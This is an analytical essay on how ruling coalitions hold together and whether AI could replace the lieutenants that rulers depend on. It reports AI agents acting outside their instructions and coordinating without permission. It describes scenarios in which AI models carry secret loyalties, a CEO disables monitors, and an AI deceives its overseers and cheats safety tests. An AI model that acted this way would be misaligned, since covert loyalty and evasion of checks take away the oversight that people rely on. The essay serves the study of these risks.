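In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. The presidency has little power of its own, but it was the only one of Xi's three main posts with a written term limit. In 2022 he took a third term as party leader. Kou (2024), in *The reshaping of the Chinese party-state under Xi Jinping's rule*, calls the outcome a return to strongman rule.

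China's collective leadership therefore lasted about thirty years on a generous count. It clearly succeeded twice, if success means a leader giving up power on time. Its failure is also a problem for Magaloni's theory, because the party still controlled appointments but Xi controlled the party. He has since removed most of the top military commanders. The party has stayed in power throughout.

### Oligarchs in Greek cities

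In the oligarchies, or governments by the few, of classical Greece (roughly 480 to 320 BC), the rulers were usually richer citizens who excluded the *demos*, the wider body of male citizens, from power. In *Classical Greek Oligarchy* (2017), Simonton argues that these oligarchs designed institutions to keep themselves united, including power-sharing arrangements, targeted repression and rewards for informers. His dissertation, *The rules of the few* (2012), describes how successful oligarchs kept power and privilege equal among themselves while dividing the demos through favours, patronage and force.

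Between 447 and 386 BC, Thebes and its neighbours shared power among four councils in each city. Citizens with enough property each belonged to one council. The councils took turns preparing proposals, which became law only if all four approved them, so a faction that dominated one council still had to persuade the other three.

It is hard to say how long Greek oligarchies usually lasted. Anderson (2018), in a review of Matthew Simonton's *Classical Greek Oligarchy*, notes that some lasted many years in Corinth and Thebes, but Simonton, in an excerpt published in 2018, calls the evidence for how oligarchs governed "lamentably thin". Any average would depend heavily on which cities left records.

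The Thirty at Athens are a well-documented example of a small ruling group that failed. These thirty men took control of the city with Spartan backing in 404 BC, after Athens lost its war with Sparta. Their leader, Critias, wanted more executions, and his colleague Theramenes wanted a broader government. Critias had Theramenes put to death. Democratic exiles then defeated the Thirty in battle and killed Critias, after the group had ruled for about eight months.

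### The devices they shared

Rotation is clearest in Mexico, where even the most powerful person in the country knew the date he would have to leave office. Venice did the most to prevent any one man from controlling its armed forces. It hired professional commanders for its wars on land and sent nobles to watch them. In 1432 the Council of Ten lured Francesco Carmagnola, Venice's most famous general, back to the city and had him beheaded for treason. China moved toward putting armed force under one man's control. Shirk points out that the party's military commission and the government used to control the armed police jointly, until the commission, which Xi heads, took sole charge.

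Mutual surveillance worked in Venice and in the Greek cities that paid informers, but it works better against large plots than small ones. If each of 12 plotters has a 10 percent chance of informing, independently of the others, the plot stays secret 28 percent of the time. A reward that doubles each plotter's chance of informing reduces this to 7 percent. A plot within a ruling group of five may need only three people, and it would stay secret 73 percent of the time without the reward and 51 percent with it.

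Losers also need a safe way out. In Mexico, Calles kept directing politics after his term until President Lázaro Cárdenas put him on a plane to the United States in 1936, but Calles could return five years later. A Venetian family that lost an election kept its seats in the Great Council, even if it had become poor. About 1.2 percent of families dropped out of the council each year before its closing, and about 0.14 percent did afterwards. Retired Chinese leaders were similarly secure until Xi's government prosecuted Zhou Yongkang, a former Standing Committee member, who was sentenced to life in prison in 2015. That case may have made retirement less attractive to Xi as well, since his successor could treat him the same way.

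The Greek oligarchs show most clearly how fear of the people they rule can hold a ruling group together. The historian P. J. Rhodes, in his 2017 review *Matthew Simonton*, summarises the argument that oligarchies survived where institutions united the elite and stopped the common people from combining against it. An oligarch who asked the people for help against a colleague might bring down the oligarchy even if he won the quarrel. But fear can also divide a group. Theramenes wanted to make concessions to hostile citizens, while Critias wanted to terrorise them.

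### The groups nobody remembers

Historians write about Venice because it lasted, so its longevity could be partly luck. A rough calculation puts a limit on how much luck can explain. Suppose there were a hundred comparable republics, each with a 2 percent risk of collapse every year, the rate Geddes and colleagues found for modern monarchies. The chance that even one would last 500 years is about one in 240. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance would be nearly one in two. So Venice was probably safer than a modern monarchy, but not necessarily by much. Some of that safety may have come from its lagoon, which protected it from invaders, and from trade profits.

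Other groups adopted the same devices and failed. After Josip Broz Tito died in 1980, Yugoslavia had a presidency of eight members who took turns as chairman. In May 1991 Serbia and its allies blocked the Croatian member from taking his turn, and war began the following month. Genoa was a maritime republic much like Venice, but Molinari notes that its clans had stronger rivalries and that it had to bring in an outside authority more than once to keep order. Rules that force factions to negotiate can lead to civil war if the factions hate each other enough. Nobody has counted all the groups that tried rotation or divided command, so we can't say what share of them lasted.

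The successful cases had a large number of people able to enforce the rules, which a handful of conspirators would lack. In Venice they were the nobles of the Great Council. In Mexico they included regional bosses, union leaders and officials waiting for promotion, all of whom would have lost out if a president had stayed past his term. A disappointed Mexican politician could also leave the party and run against it. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a son of the former president, did so in 1988 and came close enough to winning that many Mexicans believe the government stole the election. Magaloni argues that this threat forced presidents to share more with their party.

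France tried rotation with a much smaller group. After Robespierre's fall, the constitution of 1795 gave executive power to a Directory of five men, one of whom, chosen by lot, had to leave each year. Two chambers with a total of 750 deputies elected the directors and could in theory have protected the Directory. In September 1797 three of the directors used troops to remove the other two, and they also expelled more than 150 deputies. Two years later a director, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, plotted with Napoleon Bonaparte to abolish the Directory. Soldiers drove the deputies out of their hall, and within weeks Bonaparte was ruling France.

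## Could AI replace the lieutenants?

Bonaparte needed soldiers to drive the deputies out of their hall, and officers the soldiers would follow. Rulers have always depended on other people for four jobs: using force, administering the country, producing the wealth that pays for the rest, and detecting threats. A ruling group whose AI systems could do all four would have far fewer people to fear. In late 2026, AI does part of each job but cannot do any of them without people.

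### Force

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) says that autonomous weapons could already replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. In Ukraine, for example, some drones steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack. But people still build, transport and launch them, and usually choose the targets.

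Keeping a government in power also involves work that is harder to automate than destroying a vehicle. Police search flats, guard prisoners and stand outside ministries for weeks. To replace them completely, a ruler would need robots that could cope with unfamiliar buildings and frightened crowds, and other robots to repair and recharge them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Building robots that match humans at every task would still require significant technical progress.

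Partial automation could help a ruler long before that. In *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Heather Roff points out that a ruler need not worry about an autonomous weapon asking for a raise or withdrawing its support for a policy. A reader commenting on the article describes a halfway stage in which riot-control robots still need human operators. These operators would be fewer than riot police and work in a few buildings, and digital records would show what they did. A small number of armed loyalists could then supervise many unarmed operators.

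*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) predicts that armies that adopt AI will develop more formal procedures, and warns that the administrative complexity could become unmanageable. If so, automating the front line could create new lieutenants among the administrators. But the argument is about armies in general, and may not apply to a palace guard, which is much smaller.

### Administration

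During the covid pandemic, China handed part of its administration to software. The Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a red code could stop someone travelling, entering public places or even leaving home. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts that officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to keep them from travelling to a protest. Local officials chose whom the software restricted, and they used a public health system for their own purpose.

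Automation can make such behaviour harder to trace. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, argues that AI can obscure who is accountable, as well as extend a government's reach and cut its costs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. An official who can blame an algorithm is harder for the public to hold to account and for the ruler to discipline.

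A ruler could do without officials altogether only if AI could interpret vague orders, settle quarrels between ministries and notice when a policy was failing. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already draft documents, process applications and write software, but people usually set the tasks and check the results. Forethought expects cheap AI labour to help rulers even with these limits, because governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use. For example, a ruler could enforce tax law to the letter against his opponents. He would also have fewer employees who might refuse an order or leak it.

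### Production

AI in 2026 mostly does work that people do at a computer. Farms, mines and power stations still need manual workers, so a general strike could still stop a country. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on AI systems with physical bodies, argues that sufficiently advanced robots could automate all physical labour. It also argues that controlling these robots could give a few owners great economic power and might even help them stage a coup.

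A ruler could gain from automation well before it was complete. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "intelligence curse", a hypothesis modelled on countries that live off oil or minerals. Rulers of such countries depend less on a productive, educated population, so they have less reason to provide schools or freedoms. If AI workers generated most of a country's income, its rulers might likewise have less reason to provide these to anyone. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) cites a formal model in which more automation makes repression more worthwhile, and vice versa.

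Income from AI would help a leader with allies as well as with the public. It might protect a leader who has a small coalition, as other non-tax revenue does, even while every general was still human.

### Information about threats

AI has gone further in surveillance than in the other three jobs. Cameras recognise faces, and software scans posts and private messages for forbidden subjects. A speaker in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* suggests that this could reduce the principal-agent problem in surveillance, where the people who sift the information have interests of their own. An informer, for example, may invent a plot to please his superiors, or hide one he sympathises with.

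People still do much of the work of keeping order. Friend, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism*, describe city-wide face recognition and automated removal of posts as systems with no human in the loop. But Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, reports that human reviewers in China still make the final judgments on what to censor, particularly in ambiguous cases, and that nobody knows whether AI has much reduced the cost of keeping order.

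Repression also leaves AI systems less to learn from, because frightened citizens change what they say, Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to a fuller summary in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), censorship AI becomes less accurate as repression increases, and the loss is greater in a crisis, when people reveal what they really think. Yang's experiment is at least three years old, and newer language models are much better at following slang and hints, so the problem may have shrunk.

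Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that when real threats are rare, even a fairly accurate system can flag far more innocent people than threats, a problem that better data would not remove. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat and a system classifies 99 percent of people correctly. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats and about 10,000 innocent people. The police would have to ignore most of the alarms or harass thousands of harmless citizens. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can shift this trade-off but never remove it. How serious it is for a ruler still depends on the system's accuracy. At 99.99 percent, the system would flag only about as many innocent people as threats, and cheap AI investigators could look into every case. Reaching that accuracy might be the harder part, because people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks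 for.

The false alarms nearly disappear when a ruler watches only his own circle. If one of his 20 colleagues is plotting, a system with 99 percent accuracy will almost certainly flag the plotter and has only about a one-in-six chance of flagging anyone else. But the system has few past plots to learn from, and senior officials know how the surveillance works because some of them run it.

Such a system could also free the ruler from having to choose between loyalty and competence, as he must in Egorov and Sonin's model. In that model, a skilled lieutenant is dangerous because he knows when it is safe to take a bribe. A rival could not bribe software but might bribe the technician who maintains it.

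### Has AI made autocrats safer so far?

The strongest evidence that AI has helped police curb unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. Places with more unrest buy more of this technology, so simply comparing places would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that tends to bring people out to protest, and found that it led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public agencies made no such difference.

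Police agencies that bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI has begun to replace a ruler's subordinates, although those replaced were junior and the agencies still needed people to run the systems.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. They point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has deepened. Both findings could be right if surveillance prevents some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause others. Carrozza and colleagues also stress that the Communist Party relies on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. They think AI helps aspiring autocrats more than established ones, because a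 government without such a network can now buy a ready-made surveillance system.

Iran had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. When millions protested in January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Even with the cameras, it still needed men who were willing to shoot. Lian develops this point in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, an October 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, arguing that a regime can see everything and still depend on henchmen who may shirk, defect or disobey.

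Almost all of this research is about crowds, but insiders removed two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data who lost power irregularly. Nobody seems to have measured whether surveillance makes a palace coup less likely. China has some of the world's most extensive surveillance, which may have helped Xi Jinping watch his top generals, but he still distrusted them enough to purge them.

### A coup without followers

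In the full Forethought report, published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that is far more capable than the systems in these studies. They describe three ways it could let one person or a few people seize control of a country.

One is singular loyalty, in which an institution openly builds its AI systems to obey one person or a few people above the law. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and the military might rush them into service during a war scare before anyone had decided what they should do if an order was illegal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a dictator whose army and police are drones and robots designed for total loyalty. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that automation would weaken security forces' ability to check a government by overthrowing it or refusing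 its orders.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve everyone who relies on it while covertly serving one person. The head of an AI company could replace his engineers with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy systems that someone at the company had compromised years earlier. Researchers have already built AI models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears. In 2025, such deception was still basic and hard to put into a major system unnoticed. Forethought fears that automated research will make the tampering easier to hide, and that outside auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are checking.

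The third route is exclusive access, where a few people have AI capabilities that nobody else can match, for example in hacking or weapons design. It doesn't require an automated army. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has already succeeded. The tactic is the same as capturing the radio station in Singh's account of coups, except that the officers hear the news from an adviser they trust.

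The report's most important claim for the infighting argument is that a coup leader who began with human supporters could replace all of them with AI after the coup, including his closest allies. Those allies might foresee this and act first, but if they did not, he would no longer have a ruling coalition that could split.

All of this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, administration, persuasion and hacking, while using no more computing power than a human brain. It also assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought estimates that if AI were as efficient as the brain by 2030, a company could afford to run one to ten billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person.

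According to the April 2025 report, AI would have to become much more advanced before any of the three risks could arise. It has advanced quickly since, especially in hacking. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release and limited it to its own staff and selected outside organisations, partly so that they could strengthen their defences. This is a mild form of exclusive access, which the company adopted for safety. The claim about discarding every human ally depends on robots replacing soldiers, which has not happened in any army.

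### Would the machines obey?

A ruler who replaces his generals with AI has to trust the AI. In 2026 developers found that some of their own AI agents had acted outside their instructions and coordinated with one another without permission.

That is far from an attempt to take power, but a dictator whose guards organised among themselves without orders would not feel safe, whatever their reasons. Today's AI systems do not reliably obey even the companies that build them, and a coup leader would probably have less time to test them.

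Human soldiers are not reliable either, but AI systems may be more likely to fail all at once. Suppose that ten human commanders each have a 10 percent chance of turning on the ruler, independently of one another. The chance that six or more do so is about 1 in 7,000. If ten garrisons instead run copies of one AI system, and that system has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that makes it fail, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten fail together. Real commanders copy one another, so the true gap is smaller. But Forethought expects many military systems to share weaknesses if AI from a single developer designs most of them.

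The flaw might be that the AI has a goal of its own. Forethought warns that if AI systems only pretend to share their master's aims, a coup might succeed only until they seize power themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* lists the AI system itself among those that might stage a coup, and adds that a government could lose control without anyone planning it, by coming to depend on AI for critical operations. A plotter who relied on such systems would have removed the human officers who might have stopped the AI.

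Threats that work on people may not work on AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* points out that nobody can put an AI agent on trial or in prison. A ruler might not care, since he can retrain or switch off a system that disappoints him, but only if he notices the problem in time and the controls still work.

Developers could also refuse to build what the ruler wants. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, contrast "AI henchmen", which would break the law for the people they serve, with AI designed to follow the law. Law-following AI would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers and civil servants now provide, as long as the ruler could not retrain it or rewrite the law.

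### When the winning coalition shrinks

Even an obedient AI system needs people to build its data centres, supply its electricity and replace broken parts. Some of them work abroad, outside a ruler's control. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits on them. A regime cut off from new chips could use the ones it had for some years, but it could not easily make more. *On Selectorate Theory and the Narrowing Window*, a forum post, argues that AI concentrates power while making it more fragile, because so much depends on centralised and vulnerable infrastructure.

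In selectorate theory, these people would belong to the winning coalition if the leader could not stay in office without them. The simplified formula used earlier, with a budget of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, shows what happens as AI reduces the number of supporters he needs:

| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Leader's total spending | Each supporter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
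| 5 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 18.2 | 3.6 |

As W falls from ten to one, fewer people can defect, and the leader can easily replace any who do. His total spending hardly changes in this version, because a challenger would still offer his whole budget to whoever he needed. Growth Lab's talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains that the leader saves more in the full theory, which includes public goods.

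The bottom row shows how automation could go wrong for the ruler. AI has replaced most of his lieutenants, but he still needs five specialists, and only ten people in the country can do their work. He has half as many supporters as in the top row and has to spend almost twice as much on them. A general may be easy to replace, but there may be no one who can replace the only engineer who understands the command software. Replacing 95 percent of the lieutenants could therefore strengthen those who remain.

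If AI replaced the lieutenants too, W would be zero and the theory would no longer apply. The theory explains loyalty by comparing what a supporter receives from the leader with what he could expect from a challenger, and there would be no supporters. A challenger would not need supporters either, only control of the machines, and the leader's own partners might be best placed to take it.

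## Who inside the group would control the AI?

Custody of AI systems means being able to run, instruct, retrain, copy or switch off the systems a group depends on. These abilities come from different sources, so a partner who wants to take the systems from a leader has to decide which sources to take over. One person seldom holds all of them.

### What there is to hold

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They fit on a few hard drives, so a partner who copies them has the whole model. But doing a government's work would take a great many specialised chips, so a copy is of little use to someone without a data centre.

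The owner of the computers can ration the model or switch it off. AI companies often rent computers from a larger company, and each side can come to depend on the other. In 2016 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, was negotiating for cheap computing from Microsoft. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted terms that would let either side walk away at any time. Walking away later became much harder. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not build separate supercomputers for itself and for OpenAI, and had taken on "a massive dependency".

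Training shapes how a model behaves, including whom it obeys. Companies write down the behaviour they want in a document called a model specification, and engineers train the model to follow it. Someone who secretly changes the training data could change whom every later copy obeys, whereas a plotter in an army has to win over its officers.

Whoever holds an administrator account can give the system instructions, read its logs and lock other people out. The system also needs buildings and electricity, which soldiers can seize without understanding AI.

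| What someone can hold | Usual holder in a company | Usual holder in a state | Leverage over partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Security and engineering staff | The supplier, or an agency's technical staff | Can copy the model and run it elsewhere |
| Computers | The company or a cloud provider | An agency or its contractor | Can ration the model or stop it |
| Training and its rules | Researchers and the managers who approve the rules | Usually the supplier | Can change whom later versions obey |
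| Administrator accounts | Senior engineers, under the chief executive | Officials in the ministry or command that uses the system | Can give orders and lock others out |
| Buildings and power | Data-centre owners and electricity companies | The same firms, but police or soldiers can take over | Can seize the site or cut the supply |

Governments publish little about who controls each part of their AI systems, and arrangements vary. A government that buys AI may own the computers and hold the accounts while the supplier trains the system. Its officials then cannot be sure whom the system ultimately obeys, because the supplier could have trained it to secretly obey someone else.

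A partner who controls the electricity or the computers can stop the leader's drones, but cannot make them fight on his own side. Only someone who controls the accounts or the training process can direct the system. The power to stop it is still valuable if nobody else can supply the electricity or the computers. A leader whose only data centre belongs to a partner has to keep that partner satisfied, like a junta president whose government any one colleague could bring down.

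### How much AI it takes to break a group of three

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's coalition model, three partners with powers of 3, 4 and 5 stay together. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker, so the weaker won't join in. If AI raises the strongest partner's power from 5 to 6, the other two still have 7 between them, so everyone keeps his place and the strongest partner's share of the spoils rises only from 42 to 46 percent. If AI raises his power above 7, he can expel them both.

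| What AI does | Powers afterwards | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to the strongest | 3, 4, 6 | All three |
| Adds 3 to the strongest | 3, 4, 8 | 8 alone |
| Moves 1.5 from the other two to the strongest | 2.5, 3, 6.5 | 6.5 alone |
| Adds 2 to each partner | 5, 6, 7 | All three |

The strongest partner would have to increase his power by just over 40 percent to rule alone, while the middle one would have to more than double his and the weakest more than triple his. So a modest advantage in AI is most dangerous when the partner who has it is already the strongest.

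The third row is probably closest to what automation would do. If AI replaces soldiers, it strengthens whoever controls the AI and makes his colleagues' regiments worth less. The strongest partner then needs to take only just over one unit of power from the others, instead of gaining more than two while their power stays the same.

Sharing custody of an AI system can preserve the balance of power. If three partners have power {3, 4, 5}, a system worth 7 units would let any one of them rule alone if he had it to himself. But if it will act only when all three agree, none of them can use it against another, and the original balance remains. Each partner can then also veto anything the system does. In practice, nobody can measure power this precisely. The two weaker partners, with 7 units between them, might not know whether a new system had raised their colleague to 6.9 or 7.1.

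### OpenAI's founders in 2017

OpenAI's founders fought over who would control it years before they had a valuable product. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever started OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, and Musk gave about $38 million. By 2017 they believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can, would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, so they began planning a for-profit company to raise the money.

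In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever explained their conditions to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. In her notes for Musk, she wrote that one condition was non-negotiable. There had to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They wanted a guarantee that power over the company would be spread more widely after the first two or three years. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should start a company.

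In September, Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four members and the other founders would have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to 12 or 16 members, and at 16 his influence would be 25 percent. However, adding a member would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Any two members of a seven-person board could therefore block a newcomer, so Musk's four appointees could have prevented the expansion meant to dilute his control. He may have meant to give up control, but the other founders could not have forced him to.

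Brockman and Sutskever raised this problem on 20 September in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he might keep that control whatever he intended now. They disagreed with his claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. They also told Altman that they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

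Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. The plan for the new company collapsed, but the argument over control continued. In OpenAI's account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in October that Musk wanted two more seats on the non-profit's board. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, after proposing that OpenAI become part of Tesla, his car company.

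OpenAI (2024) published many of these emails while Musk was suing it, to support its claim that he had demanded absolute control. The emails show that he wanted control at the start, but they also contain his plan for giving it up. Neither side had advanced AI to use against the other. Musk could withhold money and the researchers could withhold their work, and when he left, the other three found money elsewhere.

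### Five days in November 2023

Six years later, Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, and its non-profit board had the authority to dismiss him. Sutskever, by then chief scientist and a director, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, Fortune (2026) reported from Sutskever's testimony. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and Brockman left with him.

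Microsoft offered to hire both men and anyone else who wanted to leave. Nadella acknowledged that he had been prepared to pay up to $29 billion to bring them over (Atkins 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit. Sutskever then changed sides. He later explained that he thought the company would otherwise "be destroyed" (Hemmadi 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Directors explored a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company, according to Arise News. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board.

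Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat more credible and gave Altman more leverage (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Hundreds of people might hesitate to resign if they had nowhere to go, but Microsoft could offer them jobs, computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have resumed much of their work there.

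The extent of Microsoft's influence over the outcome is debatable. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He objected to two candidates for the new board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, though he said the board could have ignored him. He also suggested a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later became a director.

The directors always had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for his replacement. In selectorate theory, the employees were part of the winning coalition, since no chief executive could run the company without them. The main investor strengthened the employees' position by making it easy for them to leave.

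Musk tried to use the courts to change who controlled OpenAI. In 2024 he sued the company, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a commitment to keep it a non-profit. He asked the court to award up to $150 billion to the non-profit and dismantle the for-profit business. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts (Ruwitch, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its commitments. Musk said he would appeal (*Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, International Business Times, 2026).

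These disputes are useful evidence because the parties were arguing about control of AI itself, but losing a power struggle is much less dangerous in a company than in a junta. A defeated member of a junta might be killed, whereas Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and later left OpenAI, still owned a stake worth about $7 billion in 2026. The parties in a company could also go to court, and both sides could expect the police to enforce the judgment.

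### If AI had done the staff's work

In November 2023 the directors needed to keep their employees. Suppose 95 percent of a company's staff resign. If people do nine tenths of the work, the company loses about 86 percent of its output. If AI does nine tenths, the company loses only about 10 percent, and a determined board might accept that. The staff could still win if the tenth that people still did included something essential, such as maintaining the computers. Otherwise, the outcome would depend much more on who had custody of the AI.

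If the directors had controlled the top administrator account, they could have locked Altman out on Friday and had the company running normally on Monday. But a chief executive usually supervises the people who manage such accounts. With control of the account, Altman could have ignored the vote and locked the directors out. They could have gone to court, but they would also have needed engineers able to carry out the court's order inside the system.

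Microsoft's offer of jobs would have meant little, but the company could have threatened to shut down the computers that ran the AI. That threat might have been enough to decide who won, although carrying it out would also have harmed Microsoft's products, which relied on OpenAI's models.

So AI workers might have let the board enforce its decision against Altman, even though most of the staff supported him. Whichever side benefited, several hundred employees would have lost their influence over the result. Brockman and Sutskever had made a similar point to Musk in 2017, when they rejected his view that being able to leave would protect them.

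### Committees and chief executives in two scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has written two scenarios that address who controls the AI. Both are stories about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, so they can show how a struggle for control might unfold but are not evidence that it would.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI systems escape human control. In the other, the government partly takes over AI development and gives control to an oversight committee. OpenBrain's chief executive is one of several members. The AI Futures Project considers such concentrated power undesirable. The committee stays together without a power struggle, so the story does not show whether infighting would break it up.

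In the later scenario, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a committee has lost control of the AI before it first meets. In July 2027 the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has many administrator permissions and private access to an AI model that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. In August he asks a few submissive employees for the remaining permissions, claiming that he is investigating spies. Once the monitors are off, copies of his AI retrain the company's systems on corrupted data. The next model appears to follow the published rules but secretly serves him.

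The president then creates the committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access and decides company policy by vote. Some members consider seizing more power, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It also passes its hidden loyalty on to its successor. The heads of rival companies suspect something and have their own AI systems examine it, but by then it is capable enough to cheat on the tests.

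One committee member already has more power than all the others combined, but the members behave as if their power were balanced like {3, 4, 5}, where no one is stronger than the other two together. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model rules out this mistake. The committee supervises the accounts, computers and buildings, but these no longer matter because the chief executive has already changed the AI's training.

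The story depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension between the two. It also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its chief executive wants power badly enough to try to seize it. Members of the team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI itself does not take over. These estimates are guesses, and they would be higher if they included takeovers by small groups. The cross-posted version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls the scenario "one plausible story among a few".

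The story also leaves open whether this would be easier for a group than for one man. More conspirators would hold more of the necessary permissions and leave fewer people outside the plot to expose it. But a chief executive with capable AI may not need other conspirators. The AI could also deceive him, because a system that was only using him would look the same as a loyal one.

The AI Futures Project suggests giving each person only the access they need, requiring several people to approve sensitive changes, and using independent layers of monitoring that no single person or AI fully understands. A ruling group could use the same precautions to stop any one member from taking over its AI. The members would still have to choose who installs the precautions, and a technician loyal to one member could leave that member a way to bypass them.

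## Would partners betray one another first?

A member who suspects that a colleague has a hidden way into the group's AI can wait for proof or lock the colleague out first. He might lock the colleague out even if he would much rather go on sharing power. Early in the nuclear age, the economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two rational sides could end up attacking because each feared the other might attack out of the same fear.

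*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980 edition) gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Business partners who could each run off with the firm's money have the same problem, as do gangsters when the police are closing in. The gang is tempted to kill any member who might inform, which gives that member a reason to inform.

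### A game for two partners

Suppose two partners rule a country with AI systems that either could turn on the other. Each must decide whether to keep sharing power or try to seize it all, without knowing the other's choice. The invented payoffs below show what each outcome is worth to one partner.

| His choice | The other shares | The other seizes |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 50 | 0 |
| Seize | 45 | 30 |

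Ruling alone is worth slightly less than sharing, perhaps because the takeover damages the country. If *q* is the probability that the other partner will share, sharing is the better choice when

50*q* > 45*q* + 30(1 − *q*), which gives *q* > 6/7.

Each partner must be at least 86 percent sure of the other's loyalty, because he loses only 5 if he betrays a loyal partner but 30 if he trusts a disloyal one.

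If seizing power alone is worth 90 instead of 45, each partner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. He gets 90 instead of 50 if the other is loyal, and 30 instead of 0 if the other isn't. Both partners then seize power and get 30 each, although both would have preferred the 50 they would get by staying loyal. Trust wouldn't prevent this, because a partner who was certain of the other's loyalty would gain even more by betraying him.

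In the version with 45, Schelling found that small doubts do not grow as each man worries about the other's worries, provided that both calculate carefully and know the basic risks. Suppose each partner has a 10 percent chance of attacking for some reason of his own, such as a mistake or a fit of rage. Both know that this is less than one in seven, so neither attacks as a precaution.

But if one partner's risk rises to 15 percent, the other does slightly better by seizing power, with an expected payoff of 42.75 instead of 42.5. The first partner foresees this and seizes power too. Both end up with 30, over 12 points less than if neither had seized power.

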